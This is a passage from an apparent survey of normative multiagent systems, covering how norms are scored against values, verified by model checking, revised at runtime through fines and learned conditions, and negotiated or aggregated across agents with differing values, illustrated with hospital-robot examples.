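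In a monotone norm set, adding a norm to any subset of the others never lowers the alignment. If the changes recorded for a norm average 0, the norm is therefore useless, because none of the changes can be negative and so all of them must be 0. Montes and Sierra tested each code by comparing every subset of its norms with the same subset plus one more norm, which takes up to 32 comparisons. Only the equality code was monotone. Each alignment is an estimate from 500 paths, so sampling error can make a useless norm look slightly harmful, and the published test allows no tolerance for this.

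Montes and Sierra conclude that every norm in the equality code except taxation is null or close to it, but a score near 0 is much weaker evidence than an exact 0. Detection scored 0.07, and it comes last in a quarter of the orders. If it contributed only in those orders, abolishing it would lower the equality score by 0.28. To decide whether to drop one norm from a finished set, a designer can simulate the set without it.

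### Effects on other values

Montes and Sierra call values compatible to degree d under a norm set if its alignment with each of them is at least d. The highest such d is therefore the set's lowest alignment. They scored each tax code on both values, and then ran another search for the code with the highest compatibility:

| Code optimised for | Equality | Fairness | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
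| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Both, multiplied | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Highest compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The equality code raised fairness from −0.59 to −0.28. The share of evaders who ended up in the poorest group rose from about 20% to 36%, although most of the other evaders became rich. The fairness score is still negative, and Montes and Sierra describe equality and fairness as very incompatible under this code. To judge whether a norm set harms a value, a designer should compare the value's score with the baseline as well as with zero.

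The best compromise scores 0.74 on both equality and fairness. Its 85% fine is the highest of the four codes. In the history that Montes and Sierra plot, it splits the society into a group with fewer than 50 coins and a group with more, and all the evaders end up in the poorer group. Compared with the code based on the product of the two scores, it gains 0.03 on equality and loses 0.14 on fairness. Montes and Sierra concede that this is arguably not much of an improvement.

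Maximising the lowest score also assumes that the two scales are comparable. For equality, a score of 0.74 means a Gini index of 0.13, while for fairness it means that 87% of evaders are in the poorest group. Nothing in the formulas shows that these two outcomes are equally good, and rescaling either formula could change which code is chosen.

Compatibility also relies on averages. If half of a norm set's histories score 1 for equality and 0 for fairness, and the other half score the reverse, the set's compatibility is 0.5, even though no single history promotes both values.

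### Checking every path

Averages are of little use for ruling out an event, such as a robot hitting a patient. In model checking, a program determines whether a property holds on every path that a model allows. In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) represent a multiagent system as a Kripke structure, a graph of states and transitions in which each state has a list of facts true there. As in Montes and Sierra's model, norms remove transitions, leaving only the paths that obey them.

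Suppose the pharmacy's robot and the guide robot meet at a doorway that is wide enough for only one of them. A model with three states could look like this:

| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Both robots go | Collision |
| Waiting | Only the pharmacy robot goes | Clear |
| Waiting | Only the guide robot goes | Clear |
| Waiting | Both robots wait | Waiting |
| Clear | The robots return and meet again | Waiting |
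| Collision | Neither robot can move | Collision |

The hospital can write the two properties it wants in computation tree logic (CTL), a language for statements about branching futures. "AG not collision" means that no state on any path is a collision, and "AF clear" means that the doorway eventually clears on every path. Without norms, both properties fail because the robots can collide immediately.

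Adding a norm that forbids the pharmacy robot to go while the guide robot is at the doorway deletes the first two transitions in the table. To check for collisions, the program follows the remaining transitions from "waiting", which lead only to "waiting" and "clear". Inspecting these two states is enough to cover infinitely many paths.

To check that the doorway clears, the program works backwards. It marks the "clear" state, then marks any state whose transitions all lead to marked states, and repeats this until nothing changes. "Waiting" stays unmarked because one of its transitions leads back to itself. The property fails because both robots could wait forever, like the simulated cars that all gave way to each other. A second norm, which obliges the guide robot to go at once, removes that transition. The only remaining transition from "waiting" leads to "clear", so both properties now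 hold.

If a norm set forbade every action, no paths would remain, and any claim about all paths would be trivially true. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) rules out such norm sets by requiring that agents always have at least one permitted joint action.

In *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) build norms into the logic itself. They replace CTL's "on all paths" with "it is obligatory under norm set n", so a single formula can refer to several norm sets. They show that some versions of the problem of checking such formulas can be solved in polynomial time while others need at least exponential time, depending partly on whether the user specifies what the named norm sets contain.

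These proofs assume that agents comply. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) points out that some agents in any real system may not. The hospital can test what happens when one robot ignores its norm by restoring the transitions that the norm removed and checking again. The robots can collide if the pharmacy robot ignores its norm. If the guide robot ignores its norm, they still cannot collide, but the doorway may never clear. So if the hospital can regiment only one of the two norms, it should choose the pharmacy robot's.

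### Norms that change as the system runs

In the doorway model, the norms forbid the same actions whenever a state recurs. Huang and colleagues call such norm sets static and show that they cannot achieve some goals. In their example, a producer makes one item at a time, and two customers keep asking for it. When both are asking, a static norm set can forbid the producer to serve the first customer, forbid it to serve the second, or leave it free to choose. Under either ban, one customer never gets anything. Without a ban, the producer might still serve the same customer every time.

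The solution is a dynamic norm set, which has states of its own. It tracks whose turn it is, obliges the producer to serve that customer, and then moves on to the next. Every request is now met on every path. Morales and colleagues' competing norms could not express this turn-taking rule. Huang and colleagues also describe a version that serves customers in the order they asked.

This extra power makes norms harder to find. Deciding whether a suitable static norm set exists is NP-complete, like Shoham and Tennenholtz's problem of finding a useful social law. For dynamic norm sets, Huang and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time for any general algorithm grows exponentially with the number of states in the model and the length of the property. Their proof also limits the number of norm states that a solution can need, so the search always ends.

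The number of states is itself a problem. If each of ten robots can be in any of 100 places, the model has up to 10²⁰ states, too many to examine individually. Designers therefore have to verify small parts of the system or simplify the model until it is small enough to check.

Dynamic norms can also be hard for newcomers to identify. Huang and colleagues consider an agent that joins a running system knowing which norm sets are possible but not which one is in force. With one producer and customers who always want more, taking turns and serving customers in the order they asked can produce the same sequence, so a new customer can never tell which norm is in force. A customer that can cancel a request and ask again can find out by watching how its place in the order changes.

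Checking whether a newcomer will recognise the norms no matter how it behaves takes polynomial time. Checking whether it could find a way to recognise them is PSPACE-complete, which probably makes it much harder. A system that publishes its norms, including whose turn it is, needs neither check.

### Proofs and averages compared

Model checking can find a problem that an average over sampled paths misses. Suppose that under some norm set, one path in 10,000 contains a collision. A model checker would find this path, but a sample of 500 paths, the number that Montes and Sierra use, would miss it 95% of the time. Even if none of the 500 paths contains a collision, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6 paths in 1,000 do. Montes and Sierra's paths are also only ten steps long, so they cannot reveal later collisions.

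But a proof can be too strict. With only the pharmacy robot's norm in force, the doorway fails the test because both robots might wait forever. If the guide robot decides at random each second whether to go, the chance that they wait forever is zero, and a simulation would correctly show the doorway clearing within seconds. A standard CTL check also gives only a yes or a no, so it can establish that no path includes a collision, but not that one speed limit leads to 30% fewer near-collisions than another. The hospital could sensibly use proofs to rule out what must never happen and averages to measure how well the norms otherwise serve its values.

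Neither method tests whether the model matches the real corridor. The doorway model leaves out a third robot, a visitor who steps out without looking, and a robot that brakes late on a wet floor, so the proof does not cover these cases. Sampling has the same gap, because a simulation without wet floors never produces a skid, however many paths it runs. Both methods also depend on the property or value function that somebody wrote down, so a robot that stops a centimetre from a patient still satisfies "no collision".

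Both methods also model agents' choices unrealistically. The model checker considers every permitted action, even one that no agent would choose, and the agents in the tax simulation never respond to a new norm.

### Turning rules into games

Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022), in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, use agents' incentives to predict how they will respond to a set of rules. Ostrom's framework is a general scheme for describing social interactions, which depend on physical conditions, the attributes of the community and the rules. Only the rules can easily change in the short term. The model lets a community compare sets of rules before adopting one.

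The user writes the rules as formal if-then statements. The four types of rule cover who may take part, which roles participants have, what each role can do, and what effects actions have. Physical facts have priority 0 and human rules have higher priorities, so a new rule can override an old one without anyone rewriting the old rule. To enforce a ban, the user can either make the banned action impossible (regimentation) or attach a punishment that applies with a given probability.

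A program then builds a game tree of every sequence of moves the rules allow. The user assigns payoffs to the outcomes, and the program looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. It solves the final round first, replaces that round with its expected payoffs, and works back to the start. This gives a probability for each outcome, which the community can judge by its values.

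The main example is a fishing game that comes from Ostrom's work. Alice and Bob each go to one of two spots. Keeping the better spot, or winning a fight over it, is worth 10, and the other spot is worth 5. Losing a fight costs 6, and moving between spots costs 2. If they meet at a spot, each chooses whether to stay or leave, and they fight if both make the same choice. Alice usually wins fights, but Bob is usually faster. Montes and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

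| Rules | Predicted behaviour | Fights |
|---|---|---|
| No added rules | Both usually head for the better spot | 51% |
| The first to arrive keeps the spot | Both race to the better spot, and Bob wins 62% of the time | None |
| A randomly chosen fisher announces a spot and has first claim to it | The announcer takes the better spot and the other goes straight to the second | None |

With these payoffs, the race is worth about 5.7 to Alice and 7.3 to Bob. Announcing is worth 10 to the announcer and 5 to the other. If both are equally likely to be chosen as the announcer, each gets 7.5 on average, so both should prefer announcing to racing. If Bob always announced, Alice would do better with the race.

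The 51% figure does not seem to follow from the stated payoffs. Alice wins about 63% of fights in the published results, so fighting for the better spot is worth about 4.1 to her, while leaving it to Bob is worth 3. If Bob leaves, staying is better still. She should therefore always stay, but in the published strategy she leaves 18% of the time. If she always stays, Bob can expect −0.1 from a fight and 3 from leaving, and he does even better by going straight to the second spot. Without added rules, there would be no fights, and the stronger fisher would always get the better spot. The announcement rule would still be worth adopting for fairness, but not for preventing violence.

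Another example tests whether sanctions work when someone has to choose to impose them. A player can gain 3 by cheating, which makes each of the others lose 1. A monitor who sees this can make the cheat lose 9, but loses 2 by doing so. The predicted result is that the player cheats and the monitor does nothing. Montes and colleagues then added a second monitor who could punish the first for doing nothing. The prediction stayed the same, because the second monitor would also lose 2 by punishing and has no reason to do it. In the tax model, by contrast, the authority automatically fines every evader it catches.

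Finding an equilibrium also doesn't settle which outcome the community should prefer. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, without added rules, both players always defect and earn 3 each per round. If a rule forbids a third defection in a row, each earns 12 over three rounds, or 4 per round. Under a different rule, a coin toss after each mutual defection gives one player 9 and the other nothing. Both players still always defect, and their average rises to 4.5 per round, but after two rounds there is an even chance that one player has 18 and the other has nothing. A community that judged rules by total payoff would choose the coin toss, while one that cared about equality would choose the ban.

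These games have two or three players and at most three rounds. They have to be small because the tree grows exponentially with the number of agents and rounds. If 20 robots each chose between two actions, a single round would have more than a million combinations of actions. The hospital could analyse two robots at a doorway this way, but not the whole corridor.

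## Noticing that norms no longer serve values, and revising them

A norm set that passes every check before adoption can still stop working later. The hospital might open a ward for patients who find robots frightening, or a company might switch to faster robots. The corridor's speed limit would then apply to a situation nobody simulated. A running system needs a way to notice this and change the norm.

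### Where norms and values come apart

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, say that such a system should look for value-norm equilibrium, in which its norms fit its members' values. Each member is a person or organisation paired with the software agent that acts for it. The equilibrium may not last, because members come and go, people's priorities shift, and new technology or laws change the norms. A near-equilibrium can be enough, and some disobedience may even be desirable.

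The paper is a research agenda without experiments. It gives no formulas for the measures it proposes, and nobody has yet tested whether they work. Its most concrete part is a list of six kinds of misalignment, with examples mostly from a pandemic:

| What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|
| A member's action and the same member's values | Someone gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it |
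| A member's action and a norm | Someone does not wear a mask |
| A member's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone who objects to it |
| A member's values and the society's values | A lung patient works with people who do not wear masks |
| A norm and the society's values | A vaccination requirement outlasts the pandemic |
| A norm and the society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

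A system that only counted violations would reliably detect two of these cases: the person without a mask and the passengers who ignore the rule. In the other cases everyone may be complying, and the reluctant person who gets vaccinated even raises the compliance rate.

Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want systems to watch for other signs, such as objections to a norm, falling trust in the institution, and people's sense that enforcement is unfair or burdensome. A pattern of violations suggests misalignment, though a single violation may be noise. They also propose that agents test a norm by deliberately breaking it in low-risk ways that promote a value, and give their reasons. This resembles the open disobedience that Slavkovik and colleagues would log as a signal for reform.

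### Measuring misalignment

Ajmeri and colleagues propose to combine these signs into indices at several levels. Each member's index would measure how far its actions satisfy its own values and the norms. Indices for groups and the whole system would combine the members' indices while taking account of minorities. Temporal indices would show whether misalignment is rising, stable or oscillating.

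A simple average would not be enough for the group index. Suppose ten companies use the corridor, and the hospital scores each one's misalignment from 0 to 1. Nine companies score 0.1, and the tenth, which carries urgent samples, scores 0.9. The average is 0.18, the same as if all ten scored 0.18 and nobody had a serious complaint. The trend matters too, because an average that has risen from 0.05 to 0.18 in six months is more worrying than one that has stayed at 0.18 for years.

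Members' motives are harder to measure. Some obey a norm because they agree with it and others because they fear the penalty, but existing compliance figures do not distinguish between them. The difference would show only if enforcement weakened and the fearful members stopped obeying.

### Two tipping points

Misalignment can build up gradually and then cause a sudden change. Ajmeri and colleagues describe two thresholds. At the first, a shift in values triggers norm revision. For example, if members lose confidence that an organisation can protect their security, enough of them might stop following its norms that it has to change them. At the second, members have adopted a norm so thoroughly that they come to want what it requires, and their values change lastingly. An organisation that knew how close it was to either threshold could decide when to revise a norm and when to resist pressure.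 Nobody has formalised these thresholds, and Ajmeri and colleagues suggest using game theory and simulations to estimate them.

A misalignment index is risky as a target because norms may change values. If the speed limit delays deliveries, the hospital can reduce misalignment by improving the limit. But the index would show the same improvement if the staff got used to waiting and stopped caring about punctuality.

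Ajmeri and colleagues want an organisation's members to reconsider their values sometimes, with software agents consulting the people they represent when necessary. Otherwise, they argue, organisations would have to keep adjusting norms to passing demands, or make them ever more rigid and complex. They want this reflection to be open to audit, but they don't explain how an auditor would tell whether members had changed their minds after reflection or simply resigned themselves.

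### Revising a fine

The revision methods that researchers have actually built are narrower. One approach keeps the norm and changes only the penalty.

Suppose that speeding is worth 5 to a robot's owner, the sensors detect 40% of violations, and the fine is 10. The expected fine is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so speeding brings an average profit of 1. Any fine above 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 would make speeding unprofitable. A fine of 13, for example, raises the expected fine to 5.2. Better sensors would also work, since at a detection rate of 60% the expected fine would be 6 even if the fine stayed at 10.

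Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, automate the choice of fine. Their program needs an estimate of how much each type of agent would pay to break a norm. It also monitors whether agents obey the norm and whether the system meets its objectives, and uses this data to train a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. For each context, such as light or heavy traffic, the network estimates how likely the system is to meet its objectives when agents obey the norm and when they break it.

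When the probability of meeting the objectives falls below a set threshold, the program revises the fine. One of its two strategies, called sensitivity, first calculates how much the violation rate has to change. Suppose the system meets its objectives 90% of the time when agents obey and 40% of the time when they don't, and the violation rate is 50%. The overall probability is then 0.65. To reach 0.80, the program solves

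0.65 + (0.40 − 0.90) × change in violation rate ≥ 0.80

The violation rate has to fall by at least 0.3, to 20%.

The program then looks for a fine that would achieve this. In one of the paper's examples, 60% of agents would pay up to 2 to break the norm, 30% would pay up to 3, and 10% would pay nothing. A fine of 3 leaves at most 30% willing to break the norm, and a fine of 4 leaves none. The program would choose 3, because 30% is closer than 0% to the target of 20%. If all the willing agents broke the norm, the system would meet its objectives only 75% of the time, and the program would have to revise the fine again.

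The other strategy, called synergy, determines only whether violations should rise or fall, then uses the nearest suitable untried fine. Under both strategies, if the system does better when agents break the norm, the program tries to increase violations. A harmful norm can therefore end up with a fine of 0, which in effect disables it.

### The ring-road experiment

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the strategies on a simulated two-lane ring road in four contexts, with either 40 or 100 cars and with or without a stationary car blocking the outer lane. The program could set the fine at 0, 1, 2 or 3 in each context, giving 256 possible configurations. The system had to keep the average lap time below 2.5 times the theoretical time and the share of cars at a standstill below 10%.

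There were six scenarios, which combined two speed limits (3 and 8 metres per second) with three mixes of cautious and brave drivers. In each scenario, the program searched from every possible starting configuration until it found one that met the objectives often enough. Dell'Anna and colleagues compared their strategies with three searches that made no use of what the network had learned:

| Search method | Average steps | Lowest and highest scenario averages |
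|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 5.0 | 1.7 to 14.1 |
| Synergy | 14.7 | 1.3 to 50.0 |
| Try the 10 closest configurations | 31.5 | 8.7 to 59.4 |
| Try the 20 closest configurations | 36.3 | 15.0 to 52.5 |
| Try all configurations within a total change of 8 | 209.4 | 174.5 to 236.4 |

The advantage of sensitivity is large, but these results are for one norm at a time. Dell'Anna and colleagues call the configurations found by the searches "optimal", meaning only that they exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set for each scenario after examining how all 256 configurations performed. Synergy was also less reliable than its average suggests. In two of the six scenarios, both with the lower speed limit, it took longer than the search of the 10 closest configurations.

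Both strategies had the most trouble when 75% of drivers were cautious and the speed limit was 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h). Only 10 configurations succeeded in this scenario, and all of them needed some disobedience, so a program that aimed for full compliance would have failed. With 40 cars and an obstacle, for example, the violation rate had to be between 9% and 17%. Traffic was presumably too slow when everyone obeyed the limit.

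### Several norms and imperfect monitoring

In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz extend the method to several norms at once, such as a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The norms can interact, because a car may have to slow down to keep its distance. The number of combinations of fines also grows quickly with the number of norms, and five norms with 12 possible fines each give 248,832 combinations in every context.

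Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that when agents' preferences are consistent, raising one fine never increases the share of agents with a reason to break any of the norms. Consistency means, for instance, that a driver who prefers going fast to going slowly does so at any following distance. Because of this result, the program can ignore lower fines when searching for ways to reduce violations. If preferences are inconsistent, a higher fine for speeding might lead some drivers to start tailgating.

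The method assumes perfect monitoring, accurate estimates of agents' preferences, and a population that does not change. In the hospital, sensors miss 60% of violations, so the expected fine would be only 2.4 when the nominal fine is 6. The method would still treat that fine as enough to deter an agent who gains 5 from a violation. It would also record undetected speeding as obedience, so near-collisions caused by speeding would count against the speed limit and make it look less useful than it is.

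### Learning a better norm from labelled behaviour

Changing the fine cannot fix a norm that prohibits the wrong behaviour. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) revise the content of norms rather than the fines. Each norm has three parts: a condition that activates it, the behaviour it prohibits, and a deadline at which it ends. For example, a vehicle that enters the second kilometre of a motorway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh kilometre.

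The program receives records of past journeys, each labelled good or bad by a person or another program, and looks for a norm that the bad journeys violate and the good ones obey. In the experiments, the labels depended on a vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions and travel time, neither of which appeared in the norms.

Suppose the hospital's norm requires robots to stay below one metre per second from the entrance to the first ward door. The hospital has labelled four trips, and the program considers applying the limit from the first ward door to the last instead:

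| Where the robot went fast | Label | Old norm | Revised norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Good | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Past the wards | Bad | Obeyed (error) | Violated |
| Near the entrance | Good | Violated (error) | Obeyed |
| In both places | Bad | Violated | Violated |

The old norm classifies two of the four trips correctly, and the revised norm classifies all four correctly. The revision keeps the same speed limit but changes where it starts and ends.

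A perfect norm may not exist for real data, so the program generates candidate norms and chooses between them by accuracy, the share of journeys they classify correctly. Dell'Anna and colleagues report that the revised norms were significantly more accurate than the originals in a traffic simulator. They call this accuracy "alignment", but it differs from Montes and Sierra's measure, an expected score for a value.

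Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. If 95 of 100 trips are good, a norm that forbids nothing is 95% accurate. A norm that forbids all five bad trips, along with ten good ones, is only 90% accurate, but a hospital worried about collisions would probably prefer the second norm.

### Why finding the best revision is hard

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* that deciding whether a norm of this kind can classify every journey correctly is NP-complete, as is Shoham and Tennenholtz's search for a useful social law. No known algorithm makes that decision quickly in every case, so the program looks for better norms rather than perfect ones.

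Trying every possible norm is impractical because there are too many. Each of a norm's three parts specifies a set of states. If the records contain 10 different states, there are 2¹⁰ possible sets for each part, and so about a billion possible norms. With 20 states there are about 10¹⁸. A program may still solve small problems exactly, and some large ones may happen to be easy, but designers can't count on an exact answer for a detailed log.

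Dell'Anna and colleagues also consider minimal revision, which changes an existing norm as little as possible. This is useful when people already accept the norm. It is NP-complete too, because the closest norm that works may be very different from the old one. The search can be easy if the hospital considers only small changes, but it may then find no norm that works. Suppose each edit adds a state to one of the three sets or removes one from it. With 20 states there are 60 possible edits and 1,770 pairs of edits, so a computer could check every norm within two edits of the old one almost instantly.

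For some records, no norm of this kind works. Suppose two robots pass through the same three states in the same order, but one stays in the first state for an extra step. If the hospital labels only the longer trip as bad, no conditional norm or set of conditional norms can separate the two trips. The system would have to record something more, such as whether a robot has blocked a doorway for too long.

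### Missed objectives and lost values

These methods react to missed objectives or bad labels, and none directly measures a loss of value. In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz likewise revise norms when enforcing them appears to be ineffective, and Morales's observer reacts to conflicts. Ajmeri and colleagues conclude that often only effectiveness or compliance drives revision. Montes and Sierra's method does measure values, but it scores simulated histories before the system adopts a norm and does not monitor the system afterwards.

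An objective can serve a value, as limiting emissions serves an environmental one, but objectives cover only what the designer thought of. Suppose the hospital requires fewer than five near-collisions a week and 95% of deliveries on time. The robots achieve both by sending all night traffic past one ward, where the patients now sleep badly. The robots have broken no norm and missed no objective, so a program that checked only for those failures would change nothing. It would also miss a change in the hospital's priorities, such as a greater concern for quiet.

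Revision from labelled behaviour could help close this gap, because the program doesn't depend on where the labels come from. A value function could supply them, for instance by labelling a trip as bad if it ends in a state with a negative safety score. This would be harder for fairness, because two hundred trips past the same ward may be unfair even though no single trip is.

Dell'Anna and colleagues mention that an evaluator could label all journeys from a bad period as negative, but they leave this case for future work. Such labels would make the program's task harder, because the bad period may differ from good ones in irrelevant ways. If night traffic was worst in December, the program might wrongly attribute the traffic to something else that happened only in December.

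Ajmeri and colleagues would use their indices to identify the norms that contribute to misalignment, and to distinguish lasting problems from temporary ones. A program would then search for changes to the norms' conditions, sanctions or priorities, and the members would deliberate over the results.

### How quickly to revise

A system that can detect misalignment still has to decide how soon to revise its norms. Ajmeri and colleagues distinguish how fast the environment, the norms and the members' values change. If norms lag behind the environment, they become irrelevant or lose people's trust. If they change too quickly, members can no longer coordinate. For example, if the corridor's rule switched between keeping right and keeping left every Monday, robots that had missed the latest change would meet the others head-on.

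The need for evidence also limits how quickly a norm can be revised. Suppose the corridor has 100 trips a week, and the safety scores of individual trips have a standard deviation of 0.5. The weekly average then has a standard error of 0.05, so a fall in alignment from 0.80 to 0.75 could easily be chance. Averaged over four weeks, the scores have a standard error of 0.025, and the same fall is twice the standard error. A serious accident would justify acting sooner. Temporary suspension, one of the safeguards that Ajmeri and colleagues list, would let the hospital stop applying a norm while it collected enough evidence to revise it.

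Searching for a new fine also takes time. If the hospital needed as many steps as the ring-road experiment, and a week of data for each, the sensitivity strategy would take about five weeks on average and the slowest search would take about four years. Both would be somewhat quicker in practice, because some steps return to configurations the program has already tried. It would be hard to defend the assumption that the population stays the same over four years.

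Delays in the agents' response can also cause the program to overcorrect. If owners take three weeks to react to a higher fine, a program that revises it every week will detect no effect and keep raising it well beyond what was necessary. It may then lower the fine just as slowly and overshoot in the other direction. Ajmeri and colleagues recommend using control theory, the study of systems with feedback and delays, to find a rate of change that members can sustain. The hospital could also wait three weeks before judging each new fine, but if the fine were too low, the speeding would continue in the meantime.

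## Agreeing on norms when agents' values differ

The companies whose robots use the corridor still have to agree to its norms, however quickly the hospital revises them. The pharmacy ranks punctuality first and the guide company ranks safety first, so even a perfect simulation would not make them want the same norms. They could bargain, merge their values into a common ranking, or vote. Montes and colleagues expect value-aware agents to use methods like these, but concede that the resulting norms may conflict with some members' values.

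### Bargaining over the wording

In *Nova*, Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021) built a program that negotiates norms. Every offer is a complete set of norms, and each norm has a type (commitment, prohibition or authorisation), an agent it applies to, an agent on the other side, a condition and an action. An authorisation binds the agent that grants it, so a hospital that authorises an officer to read a patient's record and then blocks access has violated the norm.

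In their test case, a hospital puts patient privacy before national security, and a government agency does the reverse. A short negotiation might go like this:

| Who offers | Norm |
|---|---|
| Agency | The whole agency may access patient information |
| Hospital | The agency may not access patient information |
| Agency | The whole agency may access it if there is a security case |
| Hospital | A single officer may access it if there is a security case |

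Each counteroffer revises the last offer by changing a norm's type, the agents it names, its condition, or its action. The program chooses a revision using an ontology, a structured list of facts about the domain. The ontology records, for example, that an officer is part of the agency and that written consent is better for privacy than verbal consent.

A revision's score is the total weight of the values it improves minus the total weight of the values it worsens. If the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and security 0.3, narrowing access from the agency to one officer scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The program considers only revisions with a positive score, and it scores an offer by adding up the scores of the revisions that turn the other side's first offer into it. The score does not depend on how large each change is. If the ontology listed a department between the agency and the officer,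 the program could narrow access in two steps, and the same final norm would score 0.8.

The program starts with offers many revisions away from the opponent's first offer and moves towards that offer as the deadline approaches. If several offers are equally good, it picks the one most similar to the opponent's latest offer. It accepts an offer that scores at least as high as its own next one. (The value of the printed formula changes in the wrong direction over time and would make the program accept almost at once, so the actual program presumably used the time remaining.) An opponent that knew this strategy could repeat its opening demand until the deadline and get everything it asked for.

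Sixteen computer science students negotiated for the agency against Nova and against a simpler program, which conceded one step per turn regardless of the time left. Seven had instructions to obtain unrestricted access (the "challenging" setting). The other nine could settle for one officer's access in security cases (the "concession" setting).

| Average result | Challenging: Nova | Challenging: simpler program | Concession: Nova | Concession: simpler program |
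|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score of both sides (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.7 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Rating of the agreement (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.8* | 4.6 |
| Collaboration (1–7) | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.8* | 3.3 |
| Transparency (1–7) | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8* | 4.0 |

The asterisks mark the only three differences significant at the 95% level. Aydoğan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Nova reaches better agreements faster. Three students in each setting reached no agreement with the simpler program. If those failures counted as 0, the simpler program's completed agreements averaged about 0.49 in one setting and 0.50 in the other, so Nova probably did better because it reached agreement more often. The students also argued for values the researchers had assigned them, and people may concede less readily on their own values.

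### Seeing a norm through another agent's values

Nova chooses offers similar to the opponent's last one because it doesn't know what the opponent values. Similarity is a poor substitute for that knowledge, because "may access" and "may not access" differ in only one part of the norm, yet the agency would welcome one and reject the other.

*Perspective-Dependent Value Alignment of Norms*, by Montes, Osman and Sierra (2024), gives agents a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. According to Osman's summary, an agent can then analyse a norm from the standpoint of another agent's value system as well as its own.

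Suppose the pharmacy has six robots and the guide company has two, and they keep meeting at a narrow doorway. Both companies value fairness, and both score it as 1 − 2 × Gini, applied to waiting times. But the pharmacy compares the companies' total waits, while the guide company compares the waits of individual robots. A simulation of one hour gives these results:

| Rule | Wait per pharmacy robot | Wait per guide robot | Pharmacy's score | Guide company's score |
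|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies take turns | 2 min | 6 min | 1 | 0.5 |
| First come, first served | 3 min | 3 min | 0.5 | 1 |

If the pharmacy's agent used only its own formula, it would find no good reason for anyone to object to taking turns. Scoring the same simulation with the guide company's formula would reveal the reason for the objection, and the agent could then look for a compromise. For example, using each rule half the time scores 0.75 under both formulas.

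The agent has to know or guess the other side's formula, and a wrong guess could lead it to make an offer that is meant to be generous but that the other side dislikes. A correct guess could help it exploit the other side by revealing how little the agent needs to concede.

### Merging value systems

Bargaining gets slow when hundreds of members take part. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022), Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues instead calculate a single value system for the whole group, which a program could then use to select norms. Each member numerically rates actions under each value, as in Serramia and colleagues' method, and compares the values in pairs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference.

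For each rating and each comparison, the method looks for a consensus number x close to the members' numbers r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. If all members have equal influence, it minimises

(|r₁ − x|ᵖ + |r₂ − x|ᵖ + … + |rₙ − x|ᵖ)^(1/p)

with the sum extended over all the ratings or all the comparisons. This is a standard problem called ℓp-regression, which existing software can solve efficiently. The designer chooses p, which can be any number from 1 to infinity. A higher p gives more importance to large disagreements. A disagreement of 0.7 counts 7 times as much as one of 0.1 when p = 1, but 49 times as much when p = 2.

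Suppose five companies state how strongly they prefer safety to punctuality. Four answer 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fifth, which carries urgent samples, answers 0.1.

| p | Consensus | Sum of disagreements | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.38 | 0.47 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.40 |

At p = 1, the consensus is the median, or middle answer, and the fifth company's reply makes no difference. At p = 2, it is the average. At p = ∞, only the largest disagreement matters, so the consensus lies halfway between the two extreme answers. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it gives the majority's view, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it protects the member furthest from the consensus.

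Here the egalitarian consensus is indifferent between safety and punctuality, although four of the five companies clearly prefer safety. A program that used this consensus to select norms could easily choose a different speed limit. The members therefore also have to agree on p, and may disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about the norms. *Aggregating Value Systems for Decision Support* (Lera Leri, 2024) leaves the choice of p to the decision-maker.

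At p = ∞, the weights that represent members' influence drop out of the formula. If the members were countries, the smallest could shift the result as much as the largest.

### Several agreements instead of one

A consensus of 0.5 in this example matches nobody's view. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) therefore let a population split into groups, each with its own value system. Every agent states how far it is willing to move from its original position, and agents whose positions are close enough form links. In each round, an agent moves towards its neighbours while its original position pulls it back, and it breaks links with any agent that is now too far away. Agents that remain connected end up sharing a value system.

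Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on 876 people who had evaluated energy policies for a Dutch municipality, and on 36 countries in the European Values Study. They based the agents' tolerance on the distances between all pairs of participants:

| Tolerance | Groups of residents | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Highest quartile | 3 | 1 |
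| Maximum | 1 | Not tested |

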